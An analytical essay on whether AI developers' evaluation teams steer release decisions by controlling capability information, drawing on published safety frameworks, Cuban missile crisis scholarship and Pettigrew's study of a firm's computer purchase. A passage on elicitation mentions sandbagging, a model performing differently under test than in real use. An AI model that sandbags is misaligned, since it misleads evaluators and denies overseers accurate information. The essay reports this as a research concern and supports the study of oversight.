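# Whether internal evaluation teams steer AI release decisions by controlling capability information

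## Who tests a model and who decides on its release

Companies that build large AI models test how useful and how dangerous a model could be before they release it. The tests for danger check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network, or act against its users' instructions. The employees who run these tests, before and after release, are the company's *evaluation team*. They produce *capability information*, which is test results, analysis and judgement about what a model can do and how it behaves, including its dangers. Executives make the *release decision*, which is whether to ship the model, ship it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it.

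An executive seldom has the time or training to repeat the tests, so the decision rests largely on what the evaluators report. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which may lie with whoever has the information. The chief executive of an AI company has formal authority over a launch, but it is much less clear how much real authority the evaluators have. A team with the only good evidence might get the decision it wants, or the executives might have decided months earlier and be reading its report to find support for that decision.

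Companies that build AI models do much of the testing themselves (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026). Outside evaluators get the deepest access in an *embedded assessment*, where they can reach a developer's staff, systems and documents much as an employee can. The fullest public descriptions of the internal process are developers' *safety frameworks*, published policies that link test results to required *safeguards* (misuse filters, access limits, monitoring, security). Frameworks usually do this by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability that trigger duties when a model reaches them. When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a *system card*, which reports the tests and safeguards.

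### From test to launch at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write threat models before a new model is tested. Each threat model describes how a model's abilities in one of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement) could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff use it to define two thresholds: "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" capability, which creates an unprecedented one. The *Safety Advisory Group*, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the threat models.

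Evaluators then build or adopt tests to estimate whether a model has reached the thresholds. Most are automated, and each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level. To learn what a determined attacker could get the model to do, the evaluators test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. They compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, add "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results", and submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group.

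The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies or outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain with them in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

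The Safety Advisory Group is thus a *gatekeeper*, a person or unit through whom information must pass to reach the decision-maker. On paper it is a weak one, because leadership can overrule it or decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and chair for one-year terms, so it can replace advisers whose advice it dislikes.

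The 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework give the board of directors different roles. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to having the advisory group review all reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as quoted in the essay *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said the group's purpose was to prepare leadership and the board for the safety decisions they had to make. The head of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told Bloomberg News that he would send the group a monthly report and that the group's recommendations would go to the CEO, Sam Altman, and the board, according to The Edge Singapore. In the 2025 version, the group's recommendations go to Leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from Leadership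 as necessary.

The board can still reverse a decision, a power reported in Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The change affected how evidence reaches the board by default. Directors can check a decision against the evidence if they receive the same report as the CEO at the same time. If they have to ask for the report, they must first suspect that there is something in it, and they must ask the people whose decision they are checking. Whoever can overrule a decision is in theory the one making it, as the essay observed, but only if they see the evidence.

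The same essay objects that the 2023 structure has no veto points. It calls for requiring the evaluators, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to sign off on a risky launch, and cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it. The objection applies equally to the 2025 text. Without the formal authority of a veto, any influence evaluators have on the decision comes from what they know and how they report it.

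OpenAI's arrangements were changing through 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The existing framework's thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. Staff may take the resulting determinations to the Safety Advisory Group, which seems looser than the 2025 rule that every covered model's report goes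 there.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, centres on the Risk Report, which covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then review the draft for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and this feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and release.

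The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback promptly after the approval. Their own approval is necessary only when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, points out that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even as it decides to proceed.

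Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis of a new model only if it judges that model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant release decisions, and a system card still accompanies the model, but Anthropic need not repeat the full sequence of draft, criticism and approval for each launch.

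Less is public about who decides what at the other two large American developers. According to Kumari, Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models with automated assessments and with specialist teams who try to break the safeguards by hand. It reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* lists Google DeepMind among the developers that had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that has reached a threshold goes on general release only after an internal governance body has accepted the written case for its safety.

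Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, internal and outside researchers help assess how risky a model is, and senior executives review the assessment. Meta promised not to release models it classed as high-risk and to stop developing those it classed as critical. OpenAI has acknowledged that it drew on Meta's framework for its own criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

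### Where someone can control the information

People can shape what an executive learns about a model at six points. Evaluators control some of these points, while executives control others or can take back control of them, since they set the budget and the launch date.

The earliest is the choice of tests. If nobody tests for a danger, there are no results to report. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs at scale. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, preferring to handle it through its usage policies, so results on persuasion no longer trigger anything in the chain described above. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The reason is sensible, but the change left the directors with less say over what their staff would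 measure.

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users will later find better methods. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and its internal report had disclosed the gap. But a half-hearted test of a dangerous model can produce the same score as a thorough test of a harmless one, and a reader of the summary may be unable to tell the two apart. OpenAI also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than in real use, so that even the evaluators have the wrong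 information.

Thresholds determine what follows from a test score, so whoever sets or interprets them influences the outcome, especially when a threshold requires a lot of judgement. OpenAI's rule in 2023 was to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, rated "medium" or lower. Since 2025 the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had written that showing a model had not reached an earlier threshold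 for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Staff then write the summary. At OpenAI, the people who compile the Capabilities Report decide which observations are noteworthy, and a caveat they leave out may never reach the CEO. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by sending the internal criticism with the report to the CEO and later to the board, so that they don't rely only on the drafters' account. Staff can still use the same criticism to revise the draft before it goes to the CEO.

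Evaluators can influence a release decision by reporting a finding early or holding it until after the meeting, and executives can do so by setting a date that leaves too little time for a good test. Anthropic once completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

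Who can object depends on who sees the test findings. OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cites security in a growing company as the reason. Sharing findings widely makes selective reporting risky, because someone who ran the tests may read the summary and notice what is missing.

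### Four ways a finding can relate to a decision

Suppose that evaluators report a danger and the company then restricts the model. The finding and the decision can stand in any of four relations:

- *Informing*: evaluators report what they found, and the executive changes the decision because of it.
- *Steering*: evaluators move the decision towards their own preference by choosing what to test, report, withhold or stress, and when.
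- *Binding by rule*: a test result triggers a duty that the company fixed in advance, and the executive follows it.
- *Justifying*: an executive cites the evaluators' findings for a decision made on other grounds.

An evaluator who sincerely believes a model is dangerous can steer the release decision without saying anything false, by the way they arrange accurate statements.

The four are hard to tell apart from outside, as an invented case shows. A developer plans to open a new model to all customers on 1 June. In May its evaluators test whether the model can guide a beginner through dangerous virology. On 30 May the chief executive announces that only vetted laboratories will get the biology functions, and she cites the tests. She may have wanted the open launch and changed her mind when the evaluators showed her all their results. The evaluators may have favoured restriction from the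 start, run twelve tests, put the three alarming results on the first page and sent the nine reassuring ones after the meeting. The company's framework may require restricted access above a score of 60 per cent, and she may have complied reluctantly because the model scored 64. Or she may have decided in April to restrict the model because the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and cited virology because it was a more respectable reason. The public reads the same announcement in each case, and the system card could well look the same too.

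Telling these histories apart requires knowing what the executive wanted before the findings arrived. Minutes from April about the chip shortage would suggest that she used the findings as justification. A firm April plan for an open launch would be strong evidence against that, though it would not show whether the evaluators informed her or steered her. If she drafted the announcement before the tests began, their results cannot have caused it. If she drafted it afterwards, she might still have made the same decision without them.

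The evidence that evaluators steered a decision, rather than informed it, lies in what they held back. Omission alone is not enough, because every summary leaves out most of what its author knows. The omissions must favour the outcome the evaluators prefer, and the missing results must be ones that could have changed the decision. Nine reassuring tests in a late email would qualify, but nine duplicates of a test already on the first page would not.

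The most useful evidence comes from cases of conflict. If the executive wanted to launch, the evaluators reported a serious danger and she launched anyway, their information did not give them control. If the model scored 64 and the company responded by moving the threshold to 70, the threshold did not constrain the decision. If evaluators who favoured restriction got a clean result and reported it plainly, that is evidence against steering. Where everyone wanted the same thing, the outcome is almost no evidence of who controlled it.

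The relations can also combine. A rule that applies at a score of 60 per cent limits the executive's discretion, but it gives more influence to the evaluators' choice of how much effort to spend, since another week of elicitation might raise a score from 58 to 64. A developer that adopts strict thresholds to limit discretion may therefore shift some of it from the chief executive to the evaluators.

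Real cases rarely come with records like the April minutes. The public record is richest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed members of staff. A company chooses which of its deliberations to publish, and has a strong incentive to present a release decision as a response to evidence. An unnamed employee may be describing an argument that he or she lost, and may have seen only part of the process. Such sources can be quite good on what the executive wanted earlier and on the order of events, especially where they agree against their own interests. They are weakest on what the evaluators held back, which is the evidence a case for steering would need.

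## Bureaucratic politics accounts and their critics

Governments keep better records of their arguments than companies do, and political scientists have long used those records to study how much power advisers get from what they know. Much of the debate concerns President John F. Kennedy's response to Soviet missiles in Cuba. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed the missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. Kennedy discussed them in secret for most of a week with a group of advisers, the ExCom, and on 22 October announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles.

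### Three explanations of one blockade

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave three explanations of the 1962 US blockade of Cuba in a 1969 article and again in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Each explanation starts from a different assumption about what a government is.

In Model I, the government is a single rational actor. It lists its options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one that best serves its goals. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972) lists six options open to the ExCom: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro in secret, invade, destroy the missiles in a "surgical" air strike, or blockade the island. On this model, the blockade was the sensible choice because it stopped further shipments, signalled American firmness and left the air strike available if the blockade failed.

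In Model II, the government is a loose collection of large organisations that act by routine. Leaders can order only what some organisation has prepared to do, and they learn only what the routines bring them. By 19 September 1962, for example, American organisations held several clues about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Shipping experts had noticed Soviet freighters with very large hatches riding high in the water, a sign of bulky, light cargo. Castro's pilot had boasted that Cuba had atomic weapons, and an agent had seen the rear of a missile. But refugee reports like the one about the pilot took two weeks to process, because most were worthless, and an agent's report usually needed 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. The intelligence chiefs met on the 19th and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Under Model II, these delays can account for the mistake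 without anyone having suppressed information.

In Model III, which made Allison famous, a decision results from bargaining among officials. An official's post gives him duties, allies and access to the president, and it shapes how he sees the problem, hence the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit". In a 1972 article, Allison and Morton Halperin argued that senior officials care most about the health of their organisations, which "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities", as quoted in E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Officials' power comes from formal authority, expertise and outside backing, from their skill in using these, and from their reputation for having power. Established procedures, which Allison called action-channels, determine who takes part and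 when.

Bargaining affects information as well as votes. In Allison's account, a doubtful official loses to a confident one, so officials who think an issue is 51–49 argue as though it were 90–10. The president hears several confident arguments and has to guess how unsure each official is. He may finally approve a compromise that nobody proposed.

Model III's account of the missile crisis begins with officials who saw different problems in the same photographs. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first thought that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw an opportunity to remove Castro. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had predicted the missiles and wanted to bomb them. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, feared that an American surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor. The president had told the public that there were no offensive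 missiles in Cuba and had promised to act if any appeared, so he could hardly do nothing. On Wednesday 17 October he left Washington for a campaign engagement. By the time he returned that evening, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, had united behind a blockade. They were the advisers he trusted most, and on Thursday he tentatively chose the blockade.

### The Air Force's estimate

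Most of the ExCom, including the president, at first preferred the surgical air strike. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba and designed a bombardment that would be certain to succeed. Its targets included airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. Krasner puts the plan at some 500 sorties, against about 40 known missile sites. The figures bewildered the president's advisers, who had imagined something much smaller.

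American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners of the smaller strike assumed that Soviet crews might move some of them before the bombers arrived. The Air Force therefore refused to promise that a limited strike would destroy them all. This was the blockade supporters' strongest argument when the president came back on Wednesday evening. He raised the question again on Sunday 21 October, when he called Air Force officers to his living quarters. General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, told him that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. That was a poor guarantee because a single surviving missile might have destroyed a city.

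In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts examined the label and found it misleading, because moving and reassembling a missile took about six days. Planners then worked out a limited strike in detail. By the end of that week it was under consideration again, but the blockade was already in force.

Allison thought Kennedy might have ordered the air strike on Cuba if any one of several coincidences, including the mistaken estimate, had been absent. Krasner doubts that the estimate mattered so much. McNamara's and Robert Kennedy's objections to a strike did not depend on its accuracy. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the president distrusted confident military forecasts, so he might have discounted a favourable one. No one could be sure, either, that the photographs showed every missile. American aircraft flew 20 high-altitude missions before the president's announcement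 and 85 low-level ones after it, which suggests that the analysts themselves thought they might have missed some.

Krasner is probably right that Kennedy had enough other reasons for the blockade. The estimate did make the strike harder to defend, but it is a poor example of steering. The Joint Chiefs wanted to use force, and the Air Force's caution helped McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, who opposed the strike for other reasons and had no part in producing the figure. If the planners padded the target list to get a bigger attack, the tactic backfired. More likely they used an old plan and a label that nobody had checked, as Model II would predict.

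### Halperin's list

Officials also manage information on purpose. Halperin, who had worked on Vietnam policy at the Pentagon, catalogued their methods in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). The list reads like a manual for an ambitious official. The missile crisis supplies an example of each of the main methods, though seldom with proof of intent:

- **Selective reporting.** The official passes on the facts that help his case and leaves out the rest. In September 1962 McCone was on his honeymoon on the French Riviera, from where he sent telegram after telegram about his suspicions. His deputy, General Marshall Carter, knew that the president had received the same suspicions coldly in August, and was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the CIA.
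- **Structured options.** The official draws up the choices so that only one looks reasonable. Allison described organisations "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes", in a passage quoted by Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. In the crisis, the only air strike on paper was a huge one, and a president who wanted a small one had no plan to approve.
- **Control of who is consulted.** The official brings the decision-maker together with people who hold the right views and keeps the others away. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen met the president at the airport on that Wednesday evening, and Sorensen gave him a four-page memorandum on where the advisers agreed and disagreed. He thus got his briefing on the day's argument from two opponents of the air strike.

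Halperin also lists commissioning a study from people whose answer is predictable and, as a last resort, plain distortion. Most of these methods work only while the decision-maker has no other source of information. If McCone had telegraphed the president directly, Carter's reluctance would have made no difference.

### Whether stands follow from posts

Krasner used Allison's own evidence against the slogan that where you stand depends on where you sit. The Secretary of Defense was among the least warlike members of the ExCom. Elder statesmen such as Dean Acheson had no department to defend, while Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any agency. Krasner notes that the slogan also doesn't fit Vietnam, where in 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy and the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives.

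Allison had allowed for some of this. He wrote that officials bring "baggage" to their posts, such as old commitments and personal convictions, which modifies the stands one would otherwise expect them to take. Krasner replied that this baggage was decisive in both the missile crisis and Vietnam. That is a serious problem for Model III, because an analyst can look up an official's post but has to discover his convictions case by case.

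In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), Edward Rhodes tested the premise that organizational loyalties drive decisions, using a case that should have favored it. The US Navy has three rival communities, aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and each wants money for its own kind of craft. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, has made his career in one of them. If the premise holds, spending should tilt towards carriers and aircraft under an aviator and towards submarines under a submariner. Rhodes compared the Navy's allocations under successive chiefs and found that a chief's community was a poor predictor of them. Prevailing ideas about how the Navy would fight a future war explained its choices better.

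A defender of Model III can answer that the chief is only one player. Submariners who fear an aviator chief will organise against him, so an unchanged budget may itself be the result of bargaining. This answer is fair but too convenient, because it counts both a tilted budget and an unchanged one as evidence for the model.

Another reply is that ideas need an organisation to promote them. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, studied "missionary" units, which governments create around an idea. He argued that these units face a trade-off between surviving and thriving: a unit insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy is more likely to survive but has less influence. On this view, Rhodes's emphasis on ideas is compatible with Allison's emphasis on bargaining, since officials who believe in an idea still have to fight for it.

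### Whether a president has to bargain

The other main premise is that the president must bargain with his own subordinates. Krasner thought this misdescribed who holds power. A president appoints the heads of the departments, usually picks people who share his values, and can dismiss them when they stop doing so. He also decides who gets his attention. Robert Kennedy's post as Attorney General gave him no claim to a part in the missile crisis, but he was at the centre of it because his brother wanted him there. On 27 October, after the loss of an American plane, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base, and the president overruled it. The president alone made the most important decision of the crisis, that the United States would do more than protest.

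Krasner also objected to Model III on political grounds. If the bureaucracy makes policy, voters cannot sensibly punish a president for it, and leaders gain an excuse for their failures. This is a reason to examine the model sceptically, but it has no bearing on whether the model is true.

Twenty years later, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond examined the logic of all three models. They thought that a generation had learned from *Essence of Decision* to compare explanations, but that Allison had specified the models too loosely to test. Bendor and Hammond sorted models of policymaking by four assumptions: whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. As Allison described them, Models II and III could fit the same category, so evidence for one may support the other equally well. Several of his predictions do not follow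 from his assumptions. They called Model III "an analytical kitchen sink" because it includes so many factors, even officials' metabolisms.

Bendor and Hammond made a distinction about bargaining that is important for evaluators. Officials may disagree because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but hold different beliefs about how to get it. Evidence can settle a disagreement about beliefs, leaving little need to bargain. Allison's account of the ExCom does not establish which kind of disagreement it had. Bendor and Hammond found few signs of log-rolling or split differences there. The blockade was also the option that Kennedy and his closest associates most favoured, rather than an outcome nobody had intended.

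Bendor and Hammond accept that subordinates sometimes have power over a president, and trace it to two sources. One is support outside the executive branch, for instance in Congress, which can mean that overruling them would hurt him politically. The other is information, since subordinates may know more than the president about whether a problem exists, what he could do about it and how his orders are being carried out. Their influence is greatest when he does not realise how little he knows. An adviser in that position should avoid anything that looks like bargaining, which would alert the president that something was wrong. A president can defend himself by keeping many sources of information and studying the subject. Bendor and Hammond cite Wilfrid Kohl's (1975) comparison of several models, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and his aides paid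 little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it.

Krasner, a critic of bureaucratic politics accounts, had already reached much the same view. He conceded that some options never reach the president, and that bureaucratic interests may decide policy where the president isn't paying attention. In a crisis, he added, a president may lack the time to improve on what the organisations offer him.

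The air-strike estimate suggests that attention is a weaker defence than either critique implies. Kennedy had chosen his advisers, gave the crisis nearly all his time and questioned the Air Force in person, and he still got the wrong answer. People outside the Air Force corrected it after examining the question afresh.

Allison published a revised edition with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, after several prominent critiques, including those by Rhodes and by Bendor and Hammond (Hoyt 2000). In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Barton Bernstein argues that the revision neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Model III is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a theory that predicts when they will occur.

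### Pressure from above

Superiors can also shape what their subordinates report. In the weeks before the discovery of the missiles, Kennedy was telling voters that there was no evidence of offensive weapons in Cuba. On 10 September the committee that directed American spy flights stopped sending them over the western end of the island, where the missiles were later found. It feared that the loss of another plane would cause an international outcry and end the flights altogether. Krasner reads the decision as sensitivity to the president's needs and policies. If so, Kennedy's public position helped to limit the evidence that could have contradicted it, without any request from him.

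Joshua Rovner studied such pressure in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), a history of relations between American leaders and intelligence agencies. Leaders sometimes tell analysts what to conclude, but more often they hint or repeat a question until the answer changes. Leaders can usually ignore an estimate they dislike. Rovner argues that they try to change it when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home. An intelligence agency's support then becomes valuable and its dissent dangerous, because the public believes that the agency has secret knowledge and no stake in the policy.

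In one of his cases, from 1969, the Nixon administration was defending Safeguard, an expensive missile-defence system, against a sceptical Senate. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had publicly cited the Soviet Union's large new SS-9 missile as evidence that it was seeking the ability to destroy America's missiles in a first strike. A draft intelligence estimate contained a paragraph judging it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would try to gain this ability. Laird's office objected that the paragraph contradicted his public position, and Richard Helms, the CIA's director, removed it. The State Department's intelligence bureau then restored the judgement as a footnote.

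By then Laird had chosen his policy, and the estimate threatened his justification for it. The main text omitted the analysts' view, which stayed in the document only because a second agency had seen the draft and had the right to register its dissent. Most cases leave less evidence, since an analyst who expects the objection may never write the paragraph.

### What each view predicts for evaluators

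An AI developer's evaluation team informs the release decision but does not make it. If Model I is right, the team's findings change the decision when they change the balance of risks and benefits, regardless of who presents them. Model II predicts errors that serve nobody's interests. Evaluators would reuse tests they had built for an earlier model, much as the Air Force reused its plan, and executives would choose among the options that existing safeguards allowed. Model III predicts that evaluators will press for restrictions and product managers for release, that each side will sound surer than it is, and that the result will often be a compromise, such as a launch to selected customers.

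In Krasner's view, evaluators have much less power. A chief executive who appoints the head of evaluation and the members of the advisory group will tend to hear from people who share her outlook, and she can overrule them when they don't. Evaluators would steer only the decisions she neglects, perhaps about a minor model or a technical threshold. Rhodes's result is a reason not to infer evaluators' preferences from their job title. Some may think a model is safe and want it released, so predicting their recommendations would require knowing their beliefs about AI.

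By Bendor and Hammond's argument, an evaluation team has the most influence when the chief executive does not suspect that a test was weak or a result missing. The directors in Andrew Pettigrew's study of a company's computer purchase were in roughly this position, and formal models of advice define the conditions for such influence more exactly. A second team with access to the same AI model would remove much of the first team's influence. Allies outside the company, such as regulators or journalists, could give evaluators a different kind of power, because overruling them would then hurt the company publicly. Drezner's trade-off also applies, since a separate safety unit may keep its convictions but lose its say over launches.

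In Rovner's account, the risk of a distorted report is greatest after the chief executive has announced a launch date or told critics that a model is safe. She then has a reason to want a reassuring report, and evaluators who know this may soften their findings without being asked. A report that agrees with her is then weak evidence that the evaluators persuaded her, while a warning that remains in the final report deserves more weight than usual.

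## A computer purchase steered by one manager's reports

Bendor and Hammond thought that subordinates have the most influence over a superior who does not realise how little he knows. Andrew Pettigrew, a British sociologist, had already looked for that kind of influence inside a company. For his doctoral dissertation, he studied how a large English firm bought computers. He published his findings in an article, *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), and a book, *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973). Pettigrew counted what went into and came out of one manager's office, whereas Halperin illustrated his tactics with anecdotes from Washington.

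### The firm and its technicians

Pettigrew called the firm Brian Michaels. His research covered four of its computer purchases between 1957 and 1968. He was a schoolboy at the time of the earliest, so he reconstructed that part from documents and other people's memories. He observed later events himself, as an accepted member of the firm's Management Services department. Several manufacturers competed for the main contract, which eventually reached £3.5 million.

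The department employed programmers, who wrote the computer's instructions, and systems analysts, who studied the firm's work and decided what the computer should do. The two groups fought over status and control of the work. The programmers protected themselves by keeping their methods secret, denying that outsiders were competent to judge them, and controlling the training and recruitment of newcomers. Directors who wanted a second opinion on a computer would therefore have had trouble finding one inside the firm.

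The managers of the rival specialists disagreed about which manufacturer should get the order. Jim Kenny, the head of Management Services, had his own favourite. He was also a gatekeeper between the managers and the board of directors, because the technicians reported to him, the manufacturers' salesmen dealt with him, and he advised the directors.

Pettigrew thought that a list of a manager's advantages explained little without an account of how the manager used them. According to Clark's (1978) summary of the theory in *Theorising organisational power and politics*, groups inside a firm make competing demands on its resources, then seek support from those with the authority to grant them. A good position in the flow of information is one way to win that support, and Pettigrew wanted to see how Kenny used his.

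### What Pettigrew counted

If Kenny wrote mostly about one manufacturer, that would be poor evidence of bias, because he might have been faithfully passing on what his technicians told him. Pettigrew therefore counted the references to each manufacturer in what the technicians and manufacturers told Kenny, and compared them with the references in what Kenny told the board.

An invented example shows why he needed both counts. Suppose the technicians mention manufacturers A and B 50 times each, while their manager's letters to the board mention A 30 times and B 10 times. Since the technicians mentioned both firms equally often, the three-to-one ratio in the letters must come from the manager. If the technicians had mentioned A three times as often as B, the same letters would accurately reflect their views.

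Pettigrew concluded that Kenny had biased the information reaching the board. As the link between the technicians, the manufacturers and the board, Kenny could press his own choice on the directors and pass them negative information about his rivals' choices. The board bought from the manufacturer he favoured.

The method improves on anecdote because it compares a summary with the material behind it. But a count gives a serious fault and a passing remark the same weight, and it misses most of what people said in informal conversation, where a manager might be franker than in a letter. A difference between the two counts also does not by itself show that Kenny selected unfairly, because he had good reason to drop a computer from his letters if it could not do the firm's work.

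Clark objects that Pettigrew's focus on a formal decision neglects how people keep a question from coming up for decision. In a purchase, for example, the buyer might never invite a particular manufacturer to bid. That manufacturer would barely appear in either set of communications, so comparing the two would show no bias against it.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon had described the mechanism behind Kenny's influence, which they called *uncertainty absorption*. Someone in an organisation draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The next person treats the inference as a fact, without seeing how uncertain the evidence was.

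Imagine that a programmer at Brian Michaels tests two computers and writes a ten-page report. Computer A finished the payroll in 40 minutes and computer B took 50. But A broke down twice, the manufacturer's engineer had spent the previous day tuning it, and the programmer had no time to test either machine on stock control, which would be its main job. Kenny reduces the report to one line for the board: "Tests show that A is faster." This is true, but a director who reads it cannot tell that the tests covered the wrong job, or that another sentence from the report ("A broke down twice under test") would have favored B.

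March and Simon argued that the recipient of such a line can judge it only by how far he trusts the sender, what the sender's biases are, and whether it fits what else he has heard. He cannot examine the inference itself, so the person who drew it gains influence over everything the organisation later builds on it.

An unfamiliar technology makes this worse. A director who has run warehouses can challenge a one-line verdict on a warehouse, because he remembers what goes wrong in them. Few directors in the 1960s had comparable experience of computers, so they may not even have known which questions to ask. March and Simon also observed that organisations pass on most easily what their shared vocabulary can describe. The board of a trading company has words for price and delivery date but might have none for the faults that worried a programmer, so it would hear of those faults only as a general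 verdict, or not at all. More complex evidence also has to be summarised closer to its source.

An honest manager would filter information too. Directors employ a head of Management Services so that they don't have to read ten-page test reports, and even the most scrupulous manager has to decide what to tell them. Uncertainty absorption gives a manager the opportunity to steer their decision, but showing that he did so requires separate evidence, such as Pettigrew's comparison.

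Information can also be filtered more than once on its way up. Clark points out that Pettigrew reduced the politics of the purchase to the dealings of three managers, and that their subordinates appear in the background chapters but play no part in his account of the contest. Yet a programmer who wrote up a test had already decided what to leave out, and so had the manager who forwarded it. Pettigrew measured the filtering Kenny did, and treated the information that reached Kenny as unfiltered.

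### Whether the reports decided the purchase

Kenny wanted one manufacturer and slanted what he told the board, and the board chose that manufacturer. His slanted reports caused that choice only if the directors would likely have chosen differently had they seen what he saw.

The directors might have chosen the same machine anyway. It may have been the best on offer, and a full and fair report would then have led to the same order. Or the directors may have favoured its maker from the start, because of price or reputation, and Kenny may have recommended what he knew they wanted.

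Pettigrew's evidence is thinnest on the directors, who have few aims of their own in his account. Clark describes them as "a passive reflection of the balance of power below", and doubts that any real board is so neutral. He suggests that they seem this way because Pettigrew sat in Management Services and so collected most of his material on its managers. Had he sat with the directors, he might have found them manoeuvring too. People in the middle of a political fight also tend to put it down to personalities, and Clark wonders whether Pettigrew picked up this habit from his colleagues in the department. If so, his account would exaggerate Kenny's part.

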